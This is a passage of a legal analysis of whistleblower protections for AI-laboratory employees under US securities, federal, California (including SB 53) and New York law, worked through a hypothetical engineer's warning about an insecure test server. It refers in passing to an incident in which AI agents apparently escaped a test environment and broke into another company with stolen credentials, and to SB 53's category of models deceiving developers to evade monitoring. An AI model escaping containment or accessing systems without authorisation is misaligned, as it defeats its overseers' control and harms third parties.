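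Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that required employees to get the legal department's permission before discussing internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no one who had been silenced by the form. In 2023 it also fined Monolith Resources, a private company whose exit agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI was therefore not exempt from the rule just because its shares were not publicly traded.

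An AI danger becomes a securities matter if a company misleads investors about it. If the engineer's employer had told investors that its test environments were sealed while managers knew about the open package server, her NDA could not stop her from telling the SEC. If nobody had misled investors, the rule would probably not help her.

The trade-secret immunity, which dates from 2016, protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover double damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret law. The immunity expressly covers only claims under trade-secret law, so an employer might still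 try to sue for breach of contract.

A whistleblower defense may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was reporting wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

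The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board that enforces it ruled that a hospital had broken the law merely by offering laid-off staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. An appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without adopting all the board's reasoning, and the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance on the decision in 2025.

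The act does not protect supervisors, and a researcher who uses her own judgement in assigning work to a team may count as one. It also offers little protection for warnings about danger to the public. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the board held that the act did not cover nursing-home staff who reported excessive heat, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. Statements to the press also need a clear connection with working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous would face the same objection. She would have a better case if she and her colleagues were protesting that managers punish staff who report faults.

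California goes furthest in protecting statements to the press. Since 2022, employers there generally cannot use a non-disparagement clause in an employment or exit agreement to stop someone from telling anyone about workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met that minimum, regardless of what its original terms promised.

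The California law still lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. It is untested whether a break-in by an AI agent is an unlawful act "in the workplace". A separate California law lets employees discuss their working conditions but not reveal trade secrets. In June, the engineer had seen a badly configured server but no crime, so neither law would clearly let her describe the server to a reporter. She might be able to say she thought the tests were unsafe, if her contract did not ban criticism.

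Judges can also refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, and preventing a serious accident is a plausible ground. But an employee who relies on this finds out whether a judge agrees only after the company has sued her.

### Taking copies

The right to describe something does not include a right to take the documents that prove it. Under a litigation hold, the engineer must not delete her messages, but the hold does not authorise her to send them to a private account, and her employer may sue her for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets if she does. She may still have a reason to copy the records, because her colleagues' chat disappears after 30 days and the managers who control the files may be the people she is accusing.

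US courts have no single rule for cases in which an employee hands over an employer's documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how the employee had obtained the documents, whom she gave them to, what they contained and why she handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. Kathleen Niswander had received the documents through her job and sent them only to her lawyers. She lost largely because the documents included customers' information and had little to do with her pay-discrimination claim.

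An employee who copies files has a weaker case if a litigation hold is already protecting the evidence. Her case is better if the company ignored her request to stop a deletion, especially if she copied only what would otherwise have been lost. Even then, a judge may ask why she did not have a lawyer send a preservation demand.

Mary Cafasso suspected fraud against the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data, including privileged documents and trade secrets. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected her public-policy defence because the copying was so vast and indiscriminate, and upheld the company's contract claim. The court suggested that an employee who wanted such a defence would at least have to show why she needed the particular documents. By the earlier estimate, the transcripts from the main message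 board in the July incident would come to 24 gigabytes, while the engineer's email and the reply to it would take up a few kilobytes.

The risk of taking documents also depends on who receives them. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a personnel executive had copied more than 1,800 pages for her discrimination suit. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that her employer could lawfully have dismissed her for taking a confidential appraisal, but not for her lawyer's use of it when questioning a witness. Five years later, the same court let prosecutors pursue a school-board clerk who had taken hundreds of documents for her own suit. Giving files to a journalist is riskier because the trade-secret immunity does not apply and nobody can recall the files after publication.

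Copying company documents can reduce what an employee wins even if she proves retaliation. Christine McKennon, a secretary at a Nashville newspaper company, copied financial records as "insurance" in case she lost her job. The company dismissed her, and she sued for age discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that the copying did not defeat her claim. But if the company could show that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she would normally not be reinstated, and her back pay would stop on the day it discovered the copying.

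An employee who already has copies cannot safely delete them when the company demands them back. If she expects a lawsuit, she has her own duty to preserve evidence, and deleting the copies could be spoliation. Lawyers often return the originals and agree on who will hold a secure copy until a court decides.

Some material in an AI laboratory, such as model weights, is far more dangerous to take. Weights are among a laboratory's most valuable trade secrets, and they rarely contain evidence of who ignored a warning. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems and of economic espionage for the benefit of China. His case shows how seriously prosecutors take such copying, though he was not a whistleblower. An employee who removed weights to prove a danger would have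 a different motive, but anyone who then stole her laptop could run the model.

Security records can show attackers a working method, particularly if the company has not yet fixed the flaw. Transcripts may also contain other people's passwords or private data. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access, so how an employee obtained the records is critical. Opening a restricted folder without permission may violate computer-crime law, even if she finds incriminating material there.

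Staff on classified projects, such as the AI deal between Google and the Pentagon that IBTimes UK mentions, may share classified details only with authorised people who need to know them. Even a private lawyer may not qualify. Special reporting routes exist through inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but none allows an employee to give classified files to the press.

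### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have sound reasons to restrict some information. A competitor could copy a training method for a fraction of what it cost to develop, and a published account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help attackers exploit the same flaw at other companies before those companies fix it. Customers expect their conversations to stay private. An employee may also misjudge what is safe to publish. If hundreds of people each decide for themselves, the least cautious can release something that everyone else thought too dangerous.

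These are good reasons to keep model weights, unrepaired flaws and customer data secret. They are much weaker reasons to withhold an email in which an executive refuses to delay a test, because the company could usually remove the technical details and leave the warning and the reply intact. They do not justify a lifetime ban on criticism, because an ordinary NDA already protects the secrets. Defamation law already covers false statements that damage a company's reputation, which weakens the case for using such a ban to stop unfair attacks.

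The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. This argument has some merit when a law would let staff publish files, but it is much weaker when staff would report confidentially to officials, which federal trade-secret law has allowed since 2016. Agencies sometimes leak or suffer break-ins, but a law can reduce that risk by requiring secure handling and limiting what staff hand over, while still letting them report the danger.

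## Protection under general US employment law

Even if a judge refused to enforce the engineer's confidentiality agreement, she could still lose her job. Employment in nearly every US state is "at will", so a company may dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a law forbids that reason. To be protected, she needs a law that forbids dismissal for the kind of warning she gave.

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time. By 2014, the Department of Labor was administering about 20 separate whistleblower provisions, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*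 (2014). One of them covers airline safety, but none was written for AI, so staff at AI laboratories have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting fraud brought down Enron. Enron's lawyers had advised the company that the law did not generally prevent it from silencing whistleblowers.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, as well as employees of subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. The employee's report must be about mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The full text is in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which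 investigates complaints under the section.

The report must also go to a recipient on the statute's list: a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company who supervises the employee or has authority to investigate misconduct. Representative Casar therefore counts, but state attorneys general and reporters do not. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that section 806 did not protect two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with Boeing's financial controls.

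An employee can be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act even if she is mistaken about a violation. According to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018), she must actually believe that the conduct is a violation, and a reasonable person with her training must be able to share that belief, but she does not have to name the law. The company cannot make her waive these rights or agree in advance to take disputes over them to private arbitration.

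### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's staff gained section 806 protection in November 2026. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June and filed a public one on 26 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. Neither filing triggered section 806, which applies only when a company has registered securities or must file regular reports. For a company going public, that normally happens when its registration statement takes effect, just before trading starts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the record offering described in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

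Section 806 does not use the term "issuer", which elsewhere in Sarbanes-Oxley includes a company that has filed a registration statement that is not yet effective. An Anthropic employee whose managers punished her in September for reporting fraud therefore probably has no claim under the section. She has a better argument if she made the report in September and they dismissed her in December. The section prohibits a covered company from dismissing someone for "any lawful act" of reporting, and it does not say that the company must already have been listed when she made the report.

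OpenAI is still private. It filed its own confidential paperwork in early June, as Harvey reports. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives a narrower window but names no source. Section 806 therefore did not directly cover OpenAI when employees warned executives before the Hugging Face attack, or when the company dismissed three safety staff in the autumn. Neither group could have used the section in the ordinary way, even if they had reported fraud.

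Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are both publicly traded. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June.

Some employees of private companies can use section 806 because their employer works for a listed company. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which filed reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own. The Supreme Court held that a contractor may not retaliate against its own employees for reporting fraud, because otherwise nobody who could see fraud in such funds would have protection.

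The court did not decide how far this rule extends. The government had suggested limiting it to reports about the contractor's work for the public company, and lower courts have tended to read it narrowly. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee complained that his private employer was overbilling a public company that made drugs. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim because the public company was the alleged victim and had not defrauded its own shareholders.

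OpenAI sells services to many listed companies. An employee who reported that OpenAI was helping one of them deceive its shareholders might be protected under *Lawson*, but an employee who warned about OpenAI's own test environment almost certainly would not be.

### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's award programme and a separate ban on retaliation, whose remedies are more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley's. The ban applies to any employer, listed or not. It protects OpenAI's staff now, but only if they report a possible violation of securities law to the SEC.

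The property company Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he had reported suspected violations only to senior management. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that someone who reports both internally and to the SEC is protected, even if the company retaliates only over the internal report. About 80% of SEC award recipients in 2016 had reported internally first.

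SEC rules from 2020 protect an employee only if she reported to the agency in writing before the retaliation happened. An OpenAI employee who tells only her manager that the company is misleading investors therefore has no protection under either securities law. Section 806 would protect an Anthropic employee who did the same today.

Private companies can commit securities fraud too, because the ban on deceiving investors also applies when they raise money privately.

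### Telling the police about a federal crime

Sarbanes-Oxley also made some retaliation a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), it is an offence to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about an actual or possible federal offence by knowingly harming her, including by interfering with her job. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

This law covers more kinds of wrongdoing than either securities statute, because the information can be about any federal crime, from tax evasion to hacking. It also protects any person, including a contractor, whether or not the employer is listed. But the officer must be federal or acting for the federal government, such as an FBI agent, which normally excludes Iowa's attorney general. The information must also be truthful, which is a stricter test than reasonable belief.

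The main weakness of section 1513(e) is that only prosecutors can enforce it, and they rarely seem to. Courts have generally held that employees cannot sue under it. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court let a former tax employee of the consumer-goods company S.C. Johnson use retaliation covered by the section as part of a civil racketeering suit. Such a suit requires a pattern of related crimes, which a single dismissal does not establish.

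### California

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff work in California, where Labor Code section 1102.5 protects whistleblowing employees of private companies of any size. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. The violation does not have to involve fraud.

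Under Section 1102.5, an employee may give information about a suspected violation to a government agency, a public body that is investigating, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. This list includes state attorneys general but not journalists. The section also prohibits an employer from retaliating because it thinks an employee "may disclose" such information. If a laboratory dismissed someone because it suspected she was about to answer Attorney General Bonta's subpoena, she could have a claim even though she had not yet spoken to him.

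California courts have read the section broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's supreme court held that it protects an employee who tells her employer about a violation it already knows of. The employee, a bartender, had complained to the nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), an appeals court held that the section can also protect reports about wrongdoing by people other than the employer.

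The section expressly covers disclosures that are part of the employee's job, and OSHA's guidance takes the same view of Sarbanes-Oxley. By Tomek Korbak's account, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Communicating with METR as part of his job would not defeat a claim, but neither law lists an outside evaluator as a recipient of protected disclosures.

### New York and the difference one word makes

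New York Labor Law section 740 protects employees who report violations of law. Since January 2022, it has also covered warnings about an employer's practices, even lawful ones, if the employee has reasonable grounds to see a "substantial and specific danger" to people's health or safety.

The older version of New York's whistleblower law required both an actual violation and a danger that resulted from it. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that reasonable belief in a violation was not enough. Legislators later amended the law so that a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is enough.

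New York's amended law covers former employees and many independent contractors, which matters because the AI industry hires outside testers and data workers. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislature, a regulator or the police. They can also refuse to take part in a dangerous practice, so an engineer could decline to run a test she reasonably believed was dangerous to the public. California's section 1102.5 protects a refusal only if taking part would break the law.

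Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. One exception applies when she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. The hypothetical engineer, who knows about a chat that deletes itself after 30 days, might be able to rely on this exception, but she would need some reason to think that managers would let the messages disappear.

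New Jersey and Maine, like New York, protect more than reports of illegality, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only such reports. New Jersey protects employees who object to practices that conflict with a clear public policy on health, safety or welfare. Maine protects good-faith reports of conditions that put people's health or safety at risk, though few AI researchers work there.

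Some states protect whistleblowers much less than California does. Texas signed the August letter demanding that OpenAI not punish staff for reporting "harmful" activities, but its courts give private-sector employees little protection for reporting a crime. In *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let workers sue employers who dismissed them solely for refusing to commit an illegal act. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), it refused to extend that right to a nurse who said her hospital had dismissed her for reporting a colleague.

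### The same engineer in June and in July

In her June email, the engineer warned about the open package server, not about a crime. Suppose that in late July, after the break-in, she tells the FBI what she knows about the server and the attack. The table shows whether each law would protect the two reports.

| Law | June email to her manager and the security team | Late July report to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
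| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No, because it does not concern fraud or an SEC rule | Only if her employer is covered and she also reports fraud or a breach of an SEC rule |
| Dodd-Frank | No | No, unless she also reports a securities violation to the SEC |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | No, because no federal officer received it | Yes, if the information is truthful |
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably not | Very likely |
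| New York, section 740 | Possibly | Probably |

The California result shows the central gap. California's general law gives the engineer stronger protection for telling the FBI after the attack than for warning the people who could fix the server in June, when the company could still have prevented it.

It is also uncertain whether the break-in was a crime and, if so, who committed it. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Nobody can charge an AI agent, and a company that did not know about an attack may not have had the required intent. But the engineer does not have to resolve this before she reports the break-in. Section 1513(e) covers information about a possible offence, and a Californian employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Someone who knows that agents used stolen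 credentials on another company's servers would easily have reasonable cause.

New York's law might protect the June email, but she would have to show that the danger was to public health or safety. An agent loose on the internet could steal data, which is serious but doesn't obviously threaten anyone's safety, but it could also disrupt a hospital. New York judges applying the older law often rejected claims based on dangers they considered speculative, and her employer would point out that she had no proof that any agent had escaped. She could answer that the danger was specific, because she had identified the server and the fault, and substantial, because the agents were practising cyberattacks with their usual safeguards off. Her argument is reasonable, but she couldn't be confident of winning.

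Her report to the FBI would be easier to defend in New York. She could rely on either a suspected crime or a danger that had by then caused real harm, and her June email would help show that she had already told a supervisor. Section 740 also requires an "activity, policy or practice" of the employer. Her employer might argue that the agents' attack was not one, though the way it ran its tests clearly was.

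A dispute at OpenAI shows that the gap extends beyond security tests. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the true reason, objecting to a lawful launch is not obviously a report of illegality. She would have a better argument if she had warned that the launch would break a child-protection law.

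### Are most dangers already illegal?

Opponents of new whistleblower laws can argue that this gap is smaller than campaigners suggest. An employee need not prove a violation, and under OSHA's guidance on Sarbanes-Oxley she may report one that is only "likely to occur". A Labor Department review board took the same position in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), reasoning that employees should be able to stop fraud before it happens.

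Courts have sometimes applied the reasonable-belief rule less generously. In *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), a training manager at a vaccine plant warned that his department would miss a deadline for meeting manufacturing rules and that the company might hide this from regulators. A federal appeals court rejected his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because he could reasonably have believed only that a violation might happen in the future. The rule also covers only mistakes about whether someone is breaking a law, so it does not help an engineer who correctly thinks that a dangerous test is legal.

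Consumer-protection law is a stronger basis for the argument, at least in California. Federal and state laws ban deceptive business practices, and section 1102.5 covers violations of any statute. If a laboratory promises customers on its website that it tests models in sealed environments, an employee who reports an open server may also be reporting a false promise. State officials are already applying these laws to how models behave. The multistate subpoena of June, for example, covers ChatGPT's tendency to flatter its users. A researcher who warned of that tendency could say she was reporting possible deception, though Harvey rightly points out that a subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law.

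The same reasoning can apply to securities law, but with less certainty. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a federal judge let the SEC pursue a claim that a software company had misled investors through a false security statement on its website. He dismissed most of the other claims, and the SEC dropped the remaining ones in 2025.

New AI laws may make more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reported that her company was ignoring its framework would be reporting a violation of state law, which section 1102.5 covers. California's suit over the Hugging Face incident could have a wider effect. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which Californian law has long prohibited. If a court agrees that testing agents without adequate containment is a nuisance,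 a future warning about an insecure sandbox could also count as reporting a violation.

These arguments considerably narrow the gap in California, but they depend on what the employee believed when she spoke. She does not have to cite a law in her message. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), an appeals court let a prosecutor's claim proceed because he had reason to think that continuing a murder case would be unlawful, although he had never explicitly told his superiors so. In June the hypothetical engineer thought her company was being careless but did not believe it was breaking the law, and she would have to say so if its lawyers asked her under oath. A colleague who had read the company's published safety promises could have sent the same email and had a good claim.

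## State laws written for frontier AI

The engineer's June email had little protection under California's general whistleblower law because she was reporting a danger, not a crime. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken, but only if the employee has certain duties and the danger is on a very large scale.

### Who may report, and what

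California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

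A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure. The law defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose there are four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death, injury or property damage follows
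2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The list determines which employees SB 53 covers, not what they may report. A covered employee may report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so Winshell (2025) misreads the law in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* by stating that it does not protect employees before harm occurs.

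To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on safety documents and incident reports, or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

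The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that hacks under a person's close direction does not meet the second description, however large the attack.

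These whistleblower rules cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer works on, even one trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI staff could therefore have used them to warn about the research prototype in the July incident, whatever its size.

### Recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) complains that the law does not specify whether it means the state or the US attorney general. This hardly matters, since the US attorney general is a federal authority. She also doubts whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, which is a more serious problem for anyone thinking of writing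 to Representative Casar.

The list does not include journalists, the attorneys general of other states, or outside evaluators such as METR. It also leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their incident reports to that office. Section 1102.5 still protects employees who report a violation of law to the office, but it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

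Under the last category of recipient, a colleague on the security team counts only if he is also a covered employee or has authority over the person reporting. The engineer also emailed her manager, so her report reached a qualifying recipient either way.

She could also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. An existing California law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so the Institute for Law & AI's objection that reports to officials carry no guarantee of confidentiality is not quite right.

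SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Because the ban extends to enforcement, a developer can't use a confidentiality agreement from before 2026 to block such a disclosure. The protection is less clear for former staff, because the definition of a covered employee does not mention them.

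Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work and giving remote staff an equivalent, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. The written notice might later help an employee whose status is in dispute because, unlike a posted one, it would show that the company had treated her as covered.

Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to reply to someone it can't identify. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report must be left out when that report is shared.

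A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The law does not expressly prohibit a company from trying to find out who sent a report, which is easier when fewer people have access to the channel.

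### How the bill changed in 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had already tried to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise him. In their June 2025 report, the experts observed that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might be dangerous without being illegal, and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports.

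The July version of SB 53 largely did so. The table compares that version, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), with the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

| | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Any employee, and a ban on contracts that silence outside firms working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
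| Danger | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |

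Halving the casualty threshold broadened the law, but removing most of the workforce from coverage matters more, because a lower threshold doesn't help workers the law doesn't cover.

The restriction was added late in the legislative process. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September version still described protections for "employees and contractors", but by 5 September the bill no longer covered contractors or most employees. The changes were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor", according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In its analysis for that hearing, the committee acknowledged that outside testers and auditors would no longer be protected.

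It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he could not recall many details. His office told the newspaper it was "unable to answer these questions", and the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

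### The dispute over the narrower law

The exclusion of contractors is the hardest to defend. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to discover a catastrophic risk are not employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

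Critics also object to the size of the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause that much damage. She overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause to believe there is a risk, not proof of how many people it would hurt. But her practical point is sound. Employees deciding whether to speak have to guess whether a judge would find their estimate reasonable, and for a new kind of accident they may have no earlier cases to base it on.

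Luskin criticises the exclusion of risks from lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. The exclusion might remove protection from someone who warns about how a federal agency uses a model. It should not cover a developer's own carelessness merely because the government is a customer, though the developer would probably argue that it does.

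Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the laboratories worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. His concern is weaker because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company, not statements to the press. It also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. Officials may share a report with legislators and other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

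A better argument for a narrow law is that specialists' reports are likely to be better informed, and a regulator with few AI experts could waste months on poorly informed ones. But the same argument supports protecting outside safety testers, who are also specialists.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed special rules for one industry. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that California's existing laws give employers and staff a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers may reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. Researchers do disagree, and a company can't easily train managers to recognise a protected report if experts can't agree on what counts as one.

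The groups' claim that existing law already fills the gap was less convincing. They said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but section 806 covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. They also cited a California law on unsafe working conditions, which would not help someone whose test endangers the public but not her colleagues.

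Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what many frontier developers already did and remove an incentive to cut back on safety programmes to compete. Its letter called the whistleblower protections "clear", but the law leaves the meaning of "covered employee" quite open.

Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports of safety practices that may not be illegal. This was new for California's AI companies, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that federal laws already protect staff and contractors who report safety problems in aviation, rail and the motor industry, and that California's own healthcare law protects reports of unsafe conditions. None of these laws requires the danger to threaten more than 50 people.

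### The same warning from two employees

Suppose the engineer is a safety evaluator who designs the tests and judges what the agents could do if they escaped. SB 53 almost certainly covers her because assessing that risk is her job, and her manager is a valid recipient of her report.

It is less certain that her June email describes a catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped through the package server would be evading its developer's control, and if it then attacked another company unsupervised, that would be a cyberattack of the kind the law describes. The difficulty is scale, since the July intrusion, as far as is publicly known, came nowhere near 51 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Her claim could still succeed, because it depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe in June. If her own tests had shown agents taking over systems like those used in hospitals, she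 could plausibly say that an escape might endanger many lives. Her claim would be much weaker if the email mentioned only a badly configured server and she had not considered what might follow.

If she maintains the test machines, as in the original example, her employer would say that she is responsible for keeping servers running, not for managing risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or even just its members who deal with catastrophic risk.

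She has a decent argument for the broad reading. The package server was part of the barrier that kept agents off the internet, and an employee who maintains that barrier is addressing the risks of its failure. Her claim would be stronger if her job description mentioned containment or the company had sent her the annual notice.

If a court adopted the narrow reading, SB 53 would not protect her warning, however serious the danger, though an evaluator who sent the same email about the same fault could have a claim. That would be an odd result, because Wiener and his co-sponsor wanted companies to hear about dangers early, and the people who maintain the machines are often the first to see that something is wrong with them.

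Both women could still report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law expressly preserves section 1102.5 for employees it does not cover. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including risk from models that get around oversight. If the company promised in its framework that tests ran in sealed environments, the infrastructure engineer could report the open server as a breach without estimating casualties, provided she had that promise in mind when she wrote.

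### SB 53 after the July incident

California does not have to publish figures on how employees have used the law until 1 January 2027, when the attorney general must begin reporting annually on the disclosures his office has reviewed. These reports will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers may learn how many people made disclosures but probably not whether any of them worked at OpenAI. The Office of Emergency Services must begin its own annual reports on critical safety incidents on the same date.

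The intrusion into Hugging Face may have been one of those incidents. If it was, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company's 15 days to report it ended on 4 August.

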